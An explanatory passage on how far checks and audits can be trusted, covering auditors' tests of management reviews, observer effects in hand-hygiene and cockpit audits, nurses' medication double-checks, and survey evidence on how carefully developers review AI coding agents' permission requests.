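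Under AS 2201, an auditor also generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. Similarly, one missing door record can disprove a signed round, but hundreds of matching records cannot establish that the operator paid attention. A control can still count as effective under AS 2201 if it does not work every time, so an auditor who finds that a logged review was skipped has to find out whether this happens regularly.

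In their 2010 inspections of eight large firms, PCAOB inspectors examined 309 audits that covered both a company's accounts and its internal controls. In 46 of them (15%), the firm had issued an opinion on the controls without enough evidence to support it. The inspectors frequently cited inadequate testing of management reviews. The 15% covers every kind of inadequate testing, so it does not measure how often auditors relied on a signature alone.

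The 2013 alert is still in use, and PCAOB's *Staff Guidance* page listed it in December 2025. It represents the views of the board's staff and is not binding. The standard it interprets, then called Auditing Standard No. 5, is now AS 2201. Amendments to AS 2201 that take effect on 15 December 2026 leave the ranking of evidence unchanged. However, a plan that the US securities regulator published in May 2026 would exempt many more companies from having an auditor test their controls, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*.

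### Repeating the review

The alert gives an example of what to do instead of looking for a signature. A company has four similar branches, and every month each branch's financial controller compares its expenses with the previous year's figures and with the forecast. The controller investigates any difference above a threshold set by the chief financial officer and discusses the results with that officer.

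The auditor first examines how the review is designed. If the threshold is too high, even a careful controller will miss important errors. An overstatement at one branch can also cancel out an understatement at another if the reviewer looks only at the company's total. The auditor cannot detect either weakness from a signature. The auditor also considers whether the controllers are competent and review often enough to catch an error in time.

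The auditor then picks some of the monthly reviews and repeats the analysis with the figures the controller used. Suppose the threshold is $50,000, and a branch forecast $300,000 for utilities but recorded $380,000. The auditor flags the $80,000 difference. The controller's papers should show that he flagged it too and traced the cause, such as an invoice entered twice. If the difference isn't in the papers, the review failed, even if he signed it on time.

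The auditor may also sit in on some of the meetings between the controllers and the chief financial officer, or read summaries of them. The figures need testing too, because the software that produces the expense report may omit some invoices. The controller and the auditor could then both analyse the report correctly and miss the same error, just as two nurses could both misread the same confusing label.

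Re-performance reveals most when the original figures contained a difference that the reviewer should have queried. In a month when no difference exceeds the threshold, a controller who studied the figures and one who never opened the file may both submit a signed page with no queries. An auditor could get a better test by choosing months with large differences. But under AS 1105, the auditor cannot project results from hand-picked items to the rest, so those months would show whether the controller can catch an error but not how often he does the review. Estimating how often would take a random sample, which would include many months without large differences, when the auditor cannot tell from the papers whether he did the review.

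## How far an observer's count can be trusted

If an auditor can't tell from a signed page whether anyone did the review, they can send someone to watch the next one. But people may behave differently when they are watched, another observer might count differently, and the work observed may not be representative.

### Behaviour with and without an observer

The best measurements of the observer effect, often called the Hawthorne effect, come from studies of hand hygiene. Electronic dispensers record every use of soap or alcohol rub, so researchers can compare use with and without an observer present.

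*Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley and colleagues, 2014) compared how often hospital staff used hand-hygiene dispensers within and out of sight of an auditor. For eight months, a location system tracked the auditors on two units of a teaching hospital. Staff used each dispenser within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, while they used each dispenser out of sight 1.48 times an hour. A week before the auditor came, staff had used the dispensers in the first group 1.07 times an hour.

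Even if auditors visited when the corridors were busy, that can't explain much of the difference, because the rate was only 1.50 in the few minutes before they arrived. Rates inside patients' rooms did not change significantly, which suggests that staff responded to an auditor they could see. The system counted how often staff used a dispenser, not how often they should have, so these figures do not measure how far compliance rose.

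*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, a study of an intensive care unit in São Paulo, could measure compliance because infrared sensors detected when staff should have cleaned their hands. In one phase, human observers recorded 64.7% compliance while the sensors recorded 70.6%. With no observer present, the sensors recorded 40.3% over 26,421 occasions. The observers were therefore fairly accurate about what they saw, but staff behaved differently when observers were present. Some of the gap may reflect the time of day, since the sensors also ran at night.

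Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, found no sign that staff got used to an observer. A trained student openly watched two rooms of a German intensive care unit for two and a half hours on each of ten mornings. Staff cleaned their hands more often throughout these sessions and went back to their usual rate as soon as the sessions ended.

The student recorded 70% compliance, and the researchers estimated that it was about 53% without an observer, or 24% lower. However, they also report that staff cleaned their hands 3.9 times per patient per hour with the student there and 2.6 times on other days. That drop of a third would put unobserved compliance at about 47%. Both estimates assume that staff had just as many reasons to clean their hands on the other days.

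The observer's standing may also affect the count. A well-known hygiene specialist had recorded 80% to 85% compliance in the same unit over the years, though not in the same weeks as the student observed.

These studies don't give auditors a standard correction for the effect of being watched, because its size varies. According to *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, compliance in studies before 2009 was 7 to 16 percentage points higher when staff knew about the observer than when they did not. In later studies the gap was 30 to 34 points. Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, found that the effect was short-lived and varied with the time and the auditor's location.

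*Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* lists remedies including short observation periods, time for staff to get used to observers, and comparisons with covert observation or automatic monitoring. Keeping observation periods short can conflict with giving staff time to get used to observers. In *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, a clinical trial, observers stood in the corridor with a cover story. They stopped after 15 minutes because earlier work had found that compliance tended to rise after about that long, presumably as staff began to suspect what the observers were doing. Covert observation involves deceiving people at work and is hardly possible in a cockpit, where the observer sits just behind the pilots.

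### Why checks may be more sensitive than errors

Observation seems to have less effect on medication errors. In Dean and Barber's *Validity and reliability of observational methods for studying medication administration errors* (2001), two pharmacists watched drug rounds on two wards of a British hospital in 1998. Nurses made errors at the same rate on their first observed round as on later ones. Dean and Barber concluded that worries about the method "may be unfounded".

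The evidence that observation had no effect is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The error rate would also stay constant if observation had the same effect on every round. The only comparison with unobserved periods was the share of omitted doses with a documented reason, which did not differ. That share measures record-keeping, which a nurse can complete after the observer has gone.

Still, the difference from hand hygiene has a plausible explanation. According to the hand-hygiene update, the observer effect depends on how many opportunities staff have to comply, how low compliance was at first, and how easy it is to comply. Being watched is more likely to make a nurse clean her hands than to keep her from misreading a label, because she can't avoid a misreading simply by deciding to.

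Nurses who know that a check is required can call a colleague over when they notice the observer, just as they can clean their hands. Observed rates of checking may therefore be too high even on a ward where the observed error rate is about right.

If observers mostly make people more careful, the usual lapse rate is at least as high as the one they record. The Sydney finding that only 1% of required double-checks were independent is hard to attribute to observation, because being watched should have led nurses to do more of them. The finding that 93.5% completed some kind of double-check is less certain, because observation may have raised the figure. Observers can also make people perform worse, for example by distracting or unnerving them, but none of the hand-hygiene studies found lower compliance under observation.

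### The claim that crews return to normal

LOSA relies on peer observers and confidentiality to limit the observer effect. In guidance on LOSA for maintenance and ramp workers, the FAA accepts that people "work to the rules" in front of an auditor but claims, without giving data, that those watched by peers "soon ease back into their normal behavior".

According to the method's developers, Klinect and colleagues, few crews refuse an observer. The low refusal rate and the lack of any known disciplinary action show that pilots tolerate the audit and have had little reason to fear it, but not that they fly the same way without an observer. Joseph and Moulin reviewed the method for the French civil aviation authority in *State of the Art LOSA* (2005) and found that most of the available documents came from its developers and that few were critical.

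The best evidence that crews behave normally in front of LOSA observers is indirect. Crews often break procedures on purpose while being observed, and some openly discuss it, which pilots determined to impress the observer would be unlikely to do. But these results can't show how much the crews changed their behavior, because a crew that normally omits four callouts and omits only two under observation still counts as noncompliant.

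The German study gives some reason for doubt, since its observer effect lasted two and a half hours, longer than many airline flights. The comparison is loose, because hospital staff under a hygiene audit may be more guarded than pilots with a signed promise of confidentiality. But a pilot who meets a LOSA observer only once has just that flight to return to their usual behavior.

An airline with flight recorder data could test the claim by comparing unstable approaches on flights with and without an observer. LOSA's safeguards make this difficult, because the FAA tells observers not to record names, dates or flight numbers. A trusted outside organisation could keep a separate list of the observed flights, do the comparison and release only the totals. This would show whether crews flew fewer unstable approaches when observed, but not whether they looked at more switches.

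### Observation, charts and incident reports

Even with an observer effect, observation finds far more medication errors than other methods. The systematic review *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* describes the standard way to detect errors as comparing observed doses with the prescription. Kenneth Barker, an American pharmacy researcher, developed this method decades before he and Elizabeth Flynn compared it with the alternatives.

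Flynn and colleagues (2002) used observation, chart review and incident reports to look for errors in the same doses at 36 American hospitals and nursing facilities. A research pharmacist confirmed 457 errors in 2,556 doses.

| Method | Confirmed errors found | Share of the 457 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | 300 | 66% |
| Chart review | 17 | 4% |
| Incident reports | 1 | 0.2% |

If a nurse gives the wrong amount believing it to be right, she will normally record the right amount, so the chart won't show the error. An incident report is filed only if somebody notices the error and is willing to report it. Skipped checks probably appear in incident reports even less often than such errors, because most skipped checks have no visible result. But the observers also missed about a third of the confirmed errors.

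*Systematic review of medication safety assessment methods*, which covers 28 studies published between 2000 and 2009, reports the same order. Direct observation found the most drug-related problems and incident reports found the fewest. However, Manias (2013) compared seven methods in *Detection of medication-related problems in hospital practice* and concluded that there was too little evidence to prefer any one of them for routine use.

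The most productive method depends on what a hospital is looking for. A pharmacist reading the chart may catch prescribing errors that observers on a drug round miss. Incident reports capture few errors, but they can cover every ward at all hours, and the people who write them may know why an error happened.

A higher count is not always more informative either. *Personalised, predictive and preventive medication process in hospitals* describes a study of 36 American institutions in which 605 of 3,216 doses (19%) were wrong. Of those errors, 43% were doses given at the wrong time, and leaving them out reduces the rate to about 11%. In *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?*, the error rate per patient-day was twice the rate per ordered medication, because one wrong drug made the patient's whole day count as an error.

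### Whether two observers agree

The usual way to test an observer's reliability is to have a second person score the same events separately. The share of events on which they agree is easy to calculate, but it can be high even when the observers disagree about almost every missed check.

Suppose two observers watch the same 200 checks. Each scores 180 of them (90%) as done, and they agree on 170 (85%).

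| | Second observer: done | Second observer: missed |
|---|---|---|
| First observer: done | 165 | 15 |
| First observer: missed | 15 | 5 |

Together, the two observers recorded 35 checks as missed, but they agreed on only 5 of these. Most of their agreement comes from checks that both scored as done, and much of that agreement would occur even if they scored at random.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If each observer scored 90% of checks as done without looking, both would score "done" on 81% of them (0.9 × 0.9) and "missed" on 1% (0.1 × 0.1). They would therefore agree on 82% by chance. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

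κ = (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17.

A kappa of 1 means that observers agree perfectly, and 0 means that they agree no more often than expected by chance, so these observers agreed little more often than that. If each had scored half the checks as done and they had still agreed on 85%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.7.

A low kappa is a useful warning in an audit of missed checks, because the audit depends on the rare cases in which a check is missed. Some researchers object that kappa can be low merely because lapses are rare, which is a fair criticism if the purpose is to judge the observers' skill in general. Publishing the full table of ratings alongside kappa lets readers see where the observers disagreed.

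Dean and Barber reported high reliability because their two observers found errors at the same rate. The two observers in the example also each scored 10% of checks as missed, yet they mostly disagree about which ones. Equal rates therefore show that neither observer is stricter overall, but not that they see the same errors.

Coombes, Keogh and colleagues, in *Medication Administration Evaluation and Feedback Tool*, had raters score recorded scenarios of nurses giving medicines. The raters agreed with each other on 82% of items and with their own earlier scores on 84%. The 82% agreement would be no better than chance if the raters had each passed 90% of the items, but would correspond to a kappa of 0.64 if they had each passed half.

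Observers usually agree more easily when they watch a recording than when they watch a crowded ward, where two observers may see the nurse's hands from different angles. An audit should therefore also have pairs of observers watch some of the real work.

The FAA's guide sets no minimum level of agreement between LOSA observers, and Joseph and Moulin doubted that observers could classify errors reliably. If a pilot uses the wrong words on the radio, an observer could reasonably call it a communication error, a procedural error or a lack of proficiency.

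High agreement between observers would not prove that their counts are accurate. If both wrongly count a nod as a double-check, they will agree and both overstate compliance.

### How many observations are enough

In an early study by Barker, Mikeal and Pearson, the average error rate was 12.2% in long-term care facilities and 11.0% in hospitals, but observers saw no errors in three of the facilities and four of the hospitals. Those seven may have been exceptionally careful, or the observers may have watched too few doses to see an error.

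An auditor who sees no lapses in 50 independent observations can say with 95% confidence only that the true lapse rate is below about 6%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no lapses is (1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is 5.8%. Dividing 3 by the number of observations approximates this upper bound, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 observations without a lapse.

This calculation assumes that each observation is independent, but auditors usually watch the same people several times. A nurse who skips one check is more likely to skip the next, so ten observations of her provide less information than one observation each of ten nurses. The intraclass correlation measures how similar each person's results are. It is 0 if one result gives no clue about the same person's next result, and 1 if each person either always does the check or never does.

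With *m* observations per person and an intraclass correlation of *ρ*, the design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations. For 10 observations of each of 20 people and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 200 observations are as informative as about 71 independent ones.

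| People | Observations of each | Total | Design effect | Equivalent independent observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 2.8 | 71 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 1.8 | 111 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 1.2 | 167 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 10.8 | 93 |

Watching the same 20 people five times as often adds only 22 to the equivalent number of independent observations, which cannot exceed 100 however long the audit runs. Watching more people is a much better use of the observers' time. The FAA likewise advises airlines to observe as many different crews as possible.

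The correlation of 0.2 is only an assumption, but it shows how much clustering could matter. In the Finnish study of double-checking, 32 nurses gave 1,058 doses. With that correlation, the sample would provide about as much information as 143 independent doses, and the margin of error around the observed rate of 81% would widen from about 2 percentage points to about 6. The Sydney sample was much broader, with 298 nurses.

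More observations do not make up for work that an audit leaves out. The Sydney observers did not watch between 10 pm and 7 am, and Rahe and colleagues warn that their morning-shift results do not apply to other shifts. Refusals can also distort a sample. In the American study of 36 institutions, 26 of those invited declined, and the researchers replaced them at random. If those that declined had more to hide, replacing them with institutions that agreed would not remove the bias.

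### When the observer sees danger

An observer who sees a nurse about to give a child ten times the right dose has to intervene, because an accurate count can't justify the harm. But an observer who comments on every skipped check becomes part of the safety system and no longer sees how people work without help.

Audits need a threshold for when an observer should intervene, and it should be agreed in advance. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), the threshold is serious and immediate danger to the flight. The FAA suggests that observers behave like a guest on another airline's jump seat, who would politely point out a safety concern but not critique the crew. During training, Klinect and colleagues discuss the threshold until every observer is comfortable with it.

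An observer can intervene more readily on a ward than in a cockpit, because a nurse can usually put down a syringe without risk, while an interruption during a landing may itself be dangerous. Dean and Barber's observers intervened whenever an error could have caused harm. The nurses' error rates were no different after the first intervention, so tactful interventions did not noticeably distort the results, at least on those two wards. The observer should still count an error she stopped, since it would have reached the patient if she had not been there.

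Some study designs make it harder for observers to intervene. The Sydney observers did not have the children's medication charts, so they could not recognise a dose that looked ordinary but differed from the doctor's order. A second person with access to the chart could follow the round to reduce this risk, but the nurses would then have two people watching them.

Dangerous habits are harder to deal with than immediate danger. Suppose a LOSA observer had flown with the Bedford crew a month before the crash and seen them skip the flight-control check. With the controls free, there would have been no immediate danger, and the FAA's rule would probably have kept the observer silent. Observers are also not allowed to discuss a crew's behaviour with anyone afterwards, so the airline would have learned of the missed check only as part of a total.

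Without that promise, pilots might hide the habit, and no one would learn of it. This is a good reason to protect pilots who commit ordinary lapses, but a weaker one when the lapse could kill people on the next flight. Auditors can allow for such cases by telling people beforehand which few things an observer must report, but each item added to the list gives people another reason to behave differently while the observer is there.

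### Looking and understanding

Even a perfectly reliable observer with a large random sample would record only what people did, not what they took in. The FAA's guide relies on pilots' own reports of what they were thinking.

If a pilot does nothing about an error, LOSA treats it as a failure to respond. Joseph and Moulin point out that the pilot may not have noticed the error, or may have noticed it and decided that it was harmless and that something else needed attention first. An observer in the jump seat can't tell which happened. Joseph and Moulin conclude that any reading of a pilot's aims from observation alone "remains a hypothesis" until somebody tests it.

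On a ward, an observer could cover the label straight after a check and ask the nurse what was written on it. This would come closer to testing whether she had read it, but after the first few questions, nurses there would start reading labels more carefully.

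## What nurses and developers say about their own checking

Observers can see a nurse skip a step but usually have to guess why. Researchers can ask her in an interview or survey, but her answers depend on her memory, her candour and how well she knows her own habits.

### Confidence in the double-check

Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, surveyed 389 nurses on the cancer units of three Swiss hospitals that all required double-checks of chemotherapy drugs, and 274 (70%) replied. Most were very confident in their own checks, but many were less confident in checking in general.

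| Statement | Nurses who agreed |
|---|---|
| I'm certain that I do the double-check correctly | 96% |
| I notice when I'm inattentive | 95% |
| I do a good double-check despite pressure and interruptions | 87% |
| I'm confident that I detect every important inconsistency | 83% |
| Two people sometimes make the same mistake during a double-check | 45% |
| Some colleagues rely too much on the second person | 30% |
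| In everyday practice, the double-check is often superficial routine | 28% |
| I sometimes rely too much on the second person | 15% |

Experience can't justify some of this confidence. A nurse who misses a wrong dose may never find out, so she can't know that she detects every important inconsistency. She may also not notice when her attention drifts.

The nurses were twice as likely to say that some colleagues relied too much on the second person as to say it of themselves. This difference could arise without any self-flattery. If three nurses on a unit of 20 rely too much on their colleagues, only those three should admit it, but nearly everyone could truthfully say that some colleagues do. The answers about superficial checks are harder to reconcile, because at least 23% of the nurses must have agreed both that checks were often superficial and that they did their own correctly. Many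 were presumably thinking of other people's checks.

Only 11% of the Swiss nurses agreed that their unit's rules were stricter than its everyday practice. In Sydney, observers found that about 1% of required checks met the hospital's standard of independence. The Swiss hospitals had different rules, and nurses may take more care with chemotherapy, so the Swiss nurses may have been right about their own units.

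The nurses also strongly believed that double-checking works. About 92% thought it worth the resources, and 80% expected considerably more danger to patients without it. For 95%, it was reassuring that a colleague would check a dangerous drug they had prepared, and about half felt that the check shared the responsibility. Schwappach and colleagues suggest that the value of double-checking may be partly emotional. However, a nurse who feels less responsible may check less carefully.

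These beliefs may come partly from habit. Schwappach and colleagues describe a study in which O'Connell and colleagues followed a hospital's switch from double-checking to single-checking. The nurses opposed the change at first, but a year and a half later they welcomed it and felt more accountable. Their later approval is no better evidence of how the change affected errors than their earlier opposition was.

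Medication safety officers, who support the safe use of medicines across a hospital trust, were less confident that nurses follow the rules. Halligan and colleagues asked officers at English trusts how often checks followed their trust's policy, and 48 of 123 replied. Two said always, 14 said most of the time, 16 said some of the time, and 3 said rarely. The other 13 were unsure or skipped the question.

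The officers don't do the checks themselves, and the policies they judged practice against differed widely. About two-thirds of the policies that Halligan and colleagues analysed listed one or more of the "five rights" (patient, medicine, dose, time and route) for both people to check. A minority explained how to do an independent check, and under one of these the second person was not to confirm a colleague's calculation before doing it herself. She could still hear the answer first, so a primed check could comply with that wording. So an officer who says that nurses follow policy most of the time could be describing mostly primed checks.

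### Why nurses cut checks short

Nurses often cite workload as an obstacle to double-checking. The review *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* includes a survey by Alsulami and colleagues of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital. In the survey, 85% said interruptions were a barrier to double-checking, 83% named staff shortages and workload, and 65% said a second nurse was not always available. One safety officer told Halligan and colleagues that staffing problems were making double-checks harder. The officer also said that checks might cover the items a nurse prepares but not the pump rate or how the nurse gives the drug.

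Observation partly supports these explanations. The Sydney nurses, for example, did fewer optional checks when multitasking. But agreeing that interruptions are a barrier doesn't show how many checks interruptions prevent. People also find it easier to cite workload than boredom or doubt about the rule.

Other explanations concern relationships between colleagues. The review also covers interviews with 19 nurses in New Zealand. Junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones and could struggle to find someone approachable or trustworthy to ask. An observer who sees a junior nurse agree with a senior colleague can't tell whether the junior nurse checked the dose or deferred.

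Trust can also make a check seem unnecessary. Nurses in Australian focus groups were more likely to double-check when they had less confidence in their colleague. They often skipped the identity check for patients they knew well, and new graduates were less likely to follow the rules when senior nurses skipped checks. One English safety officer worried that each nurse relies more on the other's check than on her own. If both do this, two nurses may protect the patient less than one who knows that nobody will check after her.

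Some nurses skip checks because they judge the risk to be low. The 77 Dutch nurses in one study were less likely to ask for a second check of a familiar medicine and more likely to ask when the drug or the patient's condition seemed dangerous. A skipped check can therefore be a deliberate decision, which reminders alone may not change.

What nurses said about weekend checking differed from what an observer saw. In the survey by Alsulami and colleagues, 94% of the nurses said checking did not differ between weekdays and weekends. But when Alsulami watched nurses at a children's hospital that same year, they did most steps more often at weekends. These group results can't show whether any particular nurse misjudged her own habits. The nurses' impression was also not unreasonable, since the bedside check was done less often at weekends.

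### How often developers approve without looking closely

A developer who approves an agent's actions doesn't have to find a colleague, but may face many requests in a single session. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who used AI coding agents. They recruited 124 through referrals and social media, mainly LinkedIn, and 79 through Prolific, a platform that pays research participants.

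The survey covered seven types of action, and 64% of the developers said they often or very often approved at least one type without close review. The shares for individual types were much lower, ranging from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. A developer who examines every risky command but approves every web search at a glance would count towards the 64%.

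Even so, careless approval seems to be concentrated in certain people. If each type of action had a 21% chance of being one that a given developer often approved without close review, independently of the others, then

1 − 0.79<sup>7</sup> ≈ 81%

of developers would have at least one such habit. The real figure is lower, even though 21% is the lowest of the seven rates, so the same people must account for many of the habits. Some of this clustering may come from how people fill in questionnaires, because a few respondents gave the same answer for all seven types.

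Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest link. Reviewing the finished code can reveal a bug, but it may not reveal that the agent deleted a folder or read a password file along the way. Checking actions before approving them protects against these other problems.

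Developers who inspected diffs, which show code changes line by line, less often approved four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check. Developers who inspect diffs may also be more careful in general.

Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving without close review more often than other developers,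 for six of the seven types of action.

The survey can't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. It was taken at one point in time, so some developers may have had the habit before they heard of any incident. People who tend to agree with survey questions may also report more of everything. Developers who follow security news may be more aware of their own lapses, and so report more of them without committing more.

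In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle agents' requests for permission. They interviewed 18 recruited through their own professional networks, then surveyed 115 recruited through industry contacts, Reddit and other social media. Neither group was paid. Eight of the 115 had not noticed agents asking for permission, so only the other 107 answered the questions about handling requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Some chose more than one answer, perhaps because they read certain requests, such as deletions, carefully and skim the rest.

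Later in the same survey, 75 people (70.1%) said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 51 had said they read requests carefully. At least 24 people must therefore count something less than careful reading as close attention, such as looking at the name of the file the agent wants to change. An auditor who asked only the more general question would get a much better impression of the same people.

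Practitioners also sounded stricter about what they would refuse than about how they handled requests. About 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said the same of root access, which gives full control of a computer. But people can only enforce such a limit if they notice that a request crosses it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, about a fifth of developers often let agents read sensitive files without closely reviewing the request. The two samples differ, so this doesn't show that anyone broke their own rule.

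### Why developers stop reading

Many of the developers' reasons resemble the nurses'. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that there were too many requests to go through. Another said that approving something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time. A third, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, described asking the agent to generate it and testing the result without reading anything.

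Repetition has a similar effect. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but found the requests much alike, and said that "after that, I stopped caring". In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate. They also warn against software that treats repeated approvals as a preference and approves similar actions automatically, since people may have approved the earlier ones out of fatigue.

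Some developers pay less attention when they believe the possible damage is small. Three interviewees did so when the agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. This is sensible if the sandbox works as they think it does. A record of quick clicks would look the same whether the developer had set up a sandbox or was just tired, so an auditor would have to ask the developer or inspect the settings.

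About 32% of respondents said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times. A good record on routine tasks is reasonable evidence that an agent will handle the next routine task well, but much weaker evidence that it will handle an unusual command well.

### What developers check instead

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) studied oversight more broadly in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. In July and August 2025 they interviewed 17 developers, recruited through professional contacts and referrals, who all used agents for professional work at least weekly. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the developers, partly because developers at other companies worried about confidentiality.

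These developers tried to control agents by setting limits and instructions beforehand, planning the work with them, watching them run, and reviewing the results. Most of the developers rarely watched the agents run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers assigned small tasks that finished quickly, so the finding may not apply to agents that work for hours.

A developer who approves requests without checking them because she plans to review the final code can still stop faulty code from reaching users. But her review will come too late to stop a command that has already run, such as a deletion.

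Even the final review often involved shortcuts. Some developers read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others relied on automated tests because test results were easier to read than code, and others skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd. One compared the agent's changes with its own explanation of them, which is a primed check. Several said that agents produced too much code to read, or that code they had not written was hard to understand.

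The fourth shortcut was to trust the agent when the subject was unfamiliar. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said they had reviewed every line and it "looked legit". The review may have been sincere, but someone new to a language will miss errors that an expert would see. This developer could still honestly claim in a survey to review code carefully. A junior nurse checking a senior colleague's calculation is in a similar position, but may know enough to find the mistake.

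### Which way self-reports are likely to err

People probably overstate their checking more often than they understate it, because they know they are supposed to check and a careless check usually has no visible result to remind them. Admissions of carelessness therefore deserve more weight than claims of care. Among the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, the true share who often approve something without close review is probably above 64%.

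The 64% still isn't a rate of missed checks, because respondents decided for themselves what counted as close review, and Wu and colleagues point out that a familiar or low-risk action may not need it. The figure is also a share of people, while an observed rate is a share of checks. One developer who "often" approves without close review might do so for a third of requests, and another for nearly all of them.

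The safety officers had less reason to make the checking look good, because they were describing other people's work. But part of their job is to encourage staff to report medication incidents and learn from them, so they may hear about checks mainly when something has gone wrong. That could make their view too pessimistic.

Self-selection could bias the results in either direction. A survey about permission requests may attract developers who find them irritating and approve them quickly, or developers who worry about security and read every one. Salerno and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers may have had unusually strong experiences or opinions.

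Online recruitment also brings in false answers. Wu and colleagues received 583 responses and kept 203. They removed 251 responses, all from the social media and referral group, because they were completed in less than 13 minutes. They later rejected seven by hand, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", apparently copied from a chatbot. The screening was necessary, but it may have removed real developers who rush through forms. If those people rush through approval requests too, the survey understates the problem.

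How researchers ask also affects the answers. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% of practitioners said they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the 18 interviewees described partial or no understanding. The two groups were different people, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, an interviewer's follow-up questions can expose gaps in understanding that a survey answer may not reveal.

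None of these five studies of nurses, safety officers and developers compared what participants said with a record of what the same participants did. Two related studies, neither about approval requests, suggest that these can differ. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools from early 2025 had made them faster, when they had taken 19% longer. Salerno and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study of code review that found a gap between what reviewers said they intended to do and what they did.

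## Experiments on whether people catch errors when they do check

When researchers plant an error, they know what a check should find, so they don't have to rely on what people say about their own care. But most of these experiments are simulations, and people may be more alert in them than at work, or less careful because nothing real is at stake.

### Two errors in a simulated emergency

In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses looked after a simulated patient with sepsis. The researchers randomly assigned 21 pairs to give insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check, and 22 to give midazolam, a sedative that needed only a single check. They planted a wrong dose and a wrong vial and watched whether the nurses noticed.

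| Planted error | Found, single-check drug | Found, double-check drug | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose for the patient's weight | 9% | 33% | 5.0 (0.90–27.74) |
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% | 19.9 (1.0–408.5) |

The dose result comes from 7 of 21 pairs against 2 of 22. With so few pairs, it is compatible with anything from no benefit to a very large one. The trial compared two drugs as well as two rules. Nurses know that insulin is dangerous and might have checked it more carefully regardless of the policy.

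ISMP cites the trial as evidence that double-checks work, and the vial result supports this reading. In the 2020 systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama and colleagues count the trial as showing no significant association, which the dose result supports.

All 21 pairs with insulin did the double-check, but 14 still missed the wrong dose. Nurses can spot a wrong vial by the name on its label, but a wrong dose can look normal until somebody recalculates it from the patient's weight. The researchers also saw junior nurses fail to correct a senior colleague's error, as the nurses interviewed in New Zealand had described.

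Other experiments also suggest that detection depends heavily on the type of error. In a 2010 simulation that ISMP describes, White and colleagues gave the second nurse a checklist and planted a wrong-patient error. Nurses found it 15% of the time with an ordinary checklist and 80% when the checklist included a specific instruction to verify the patient's identifiers. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, 60% of hospital staff noticed that the name on the wristband didn't match the electronic record, and 55% noticed a documented allergy.

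Detection was also high in a pharmacy study by Grasha and colleagues, who planted errors in medication carts and sample orders. An independent double-check found 95% of them, regardless of workload or time on shift. ISMP uses this figure to argue that a double-check could cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. If the check caught 33% of errors, the share of wrong doses caught in the sepsis simulation, the rate would fall only to 6.7%.

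### Independent double-checks against single checks

The Sydney observers saw too few independent checks to judge whether independence helps. A randomised trial published in March 2026 tested this in a simulation. In 41 two-hour sessions, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs to check sets of medicines that contained planted errors. Each pair used both single-checking and independent double-checking, and the researchers randomised the order of the methods and the medicines used with each. Because the same nurses used both methods, the result could not be due to one group of nurses being more careful than another.

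| Nurses | Errors found, single check | Errors found, independent double-check | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01–1.21) |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86–1.11) |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11–1.44) |

A ratio above 1 means double-checking found more errors. Double-checking helped experienced nurses but made no clear difference for early-career ones. A rough calculation from the two intervals suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in 100.

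Experienced nurses also found fewer errors than early-career nurses when checking alone, though that difference could be due to chance. If it is real, double-checking may have helped partly by making up for less careful single checks.

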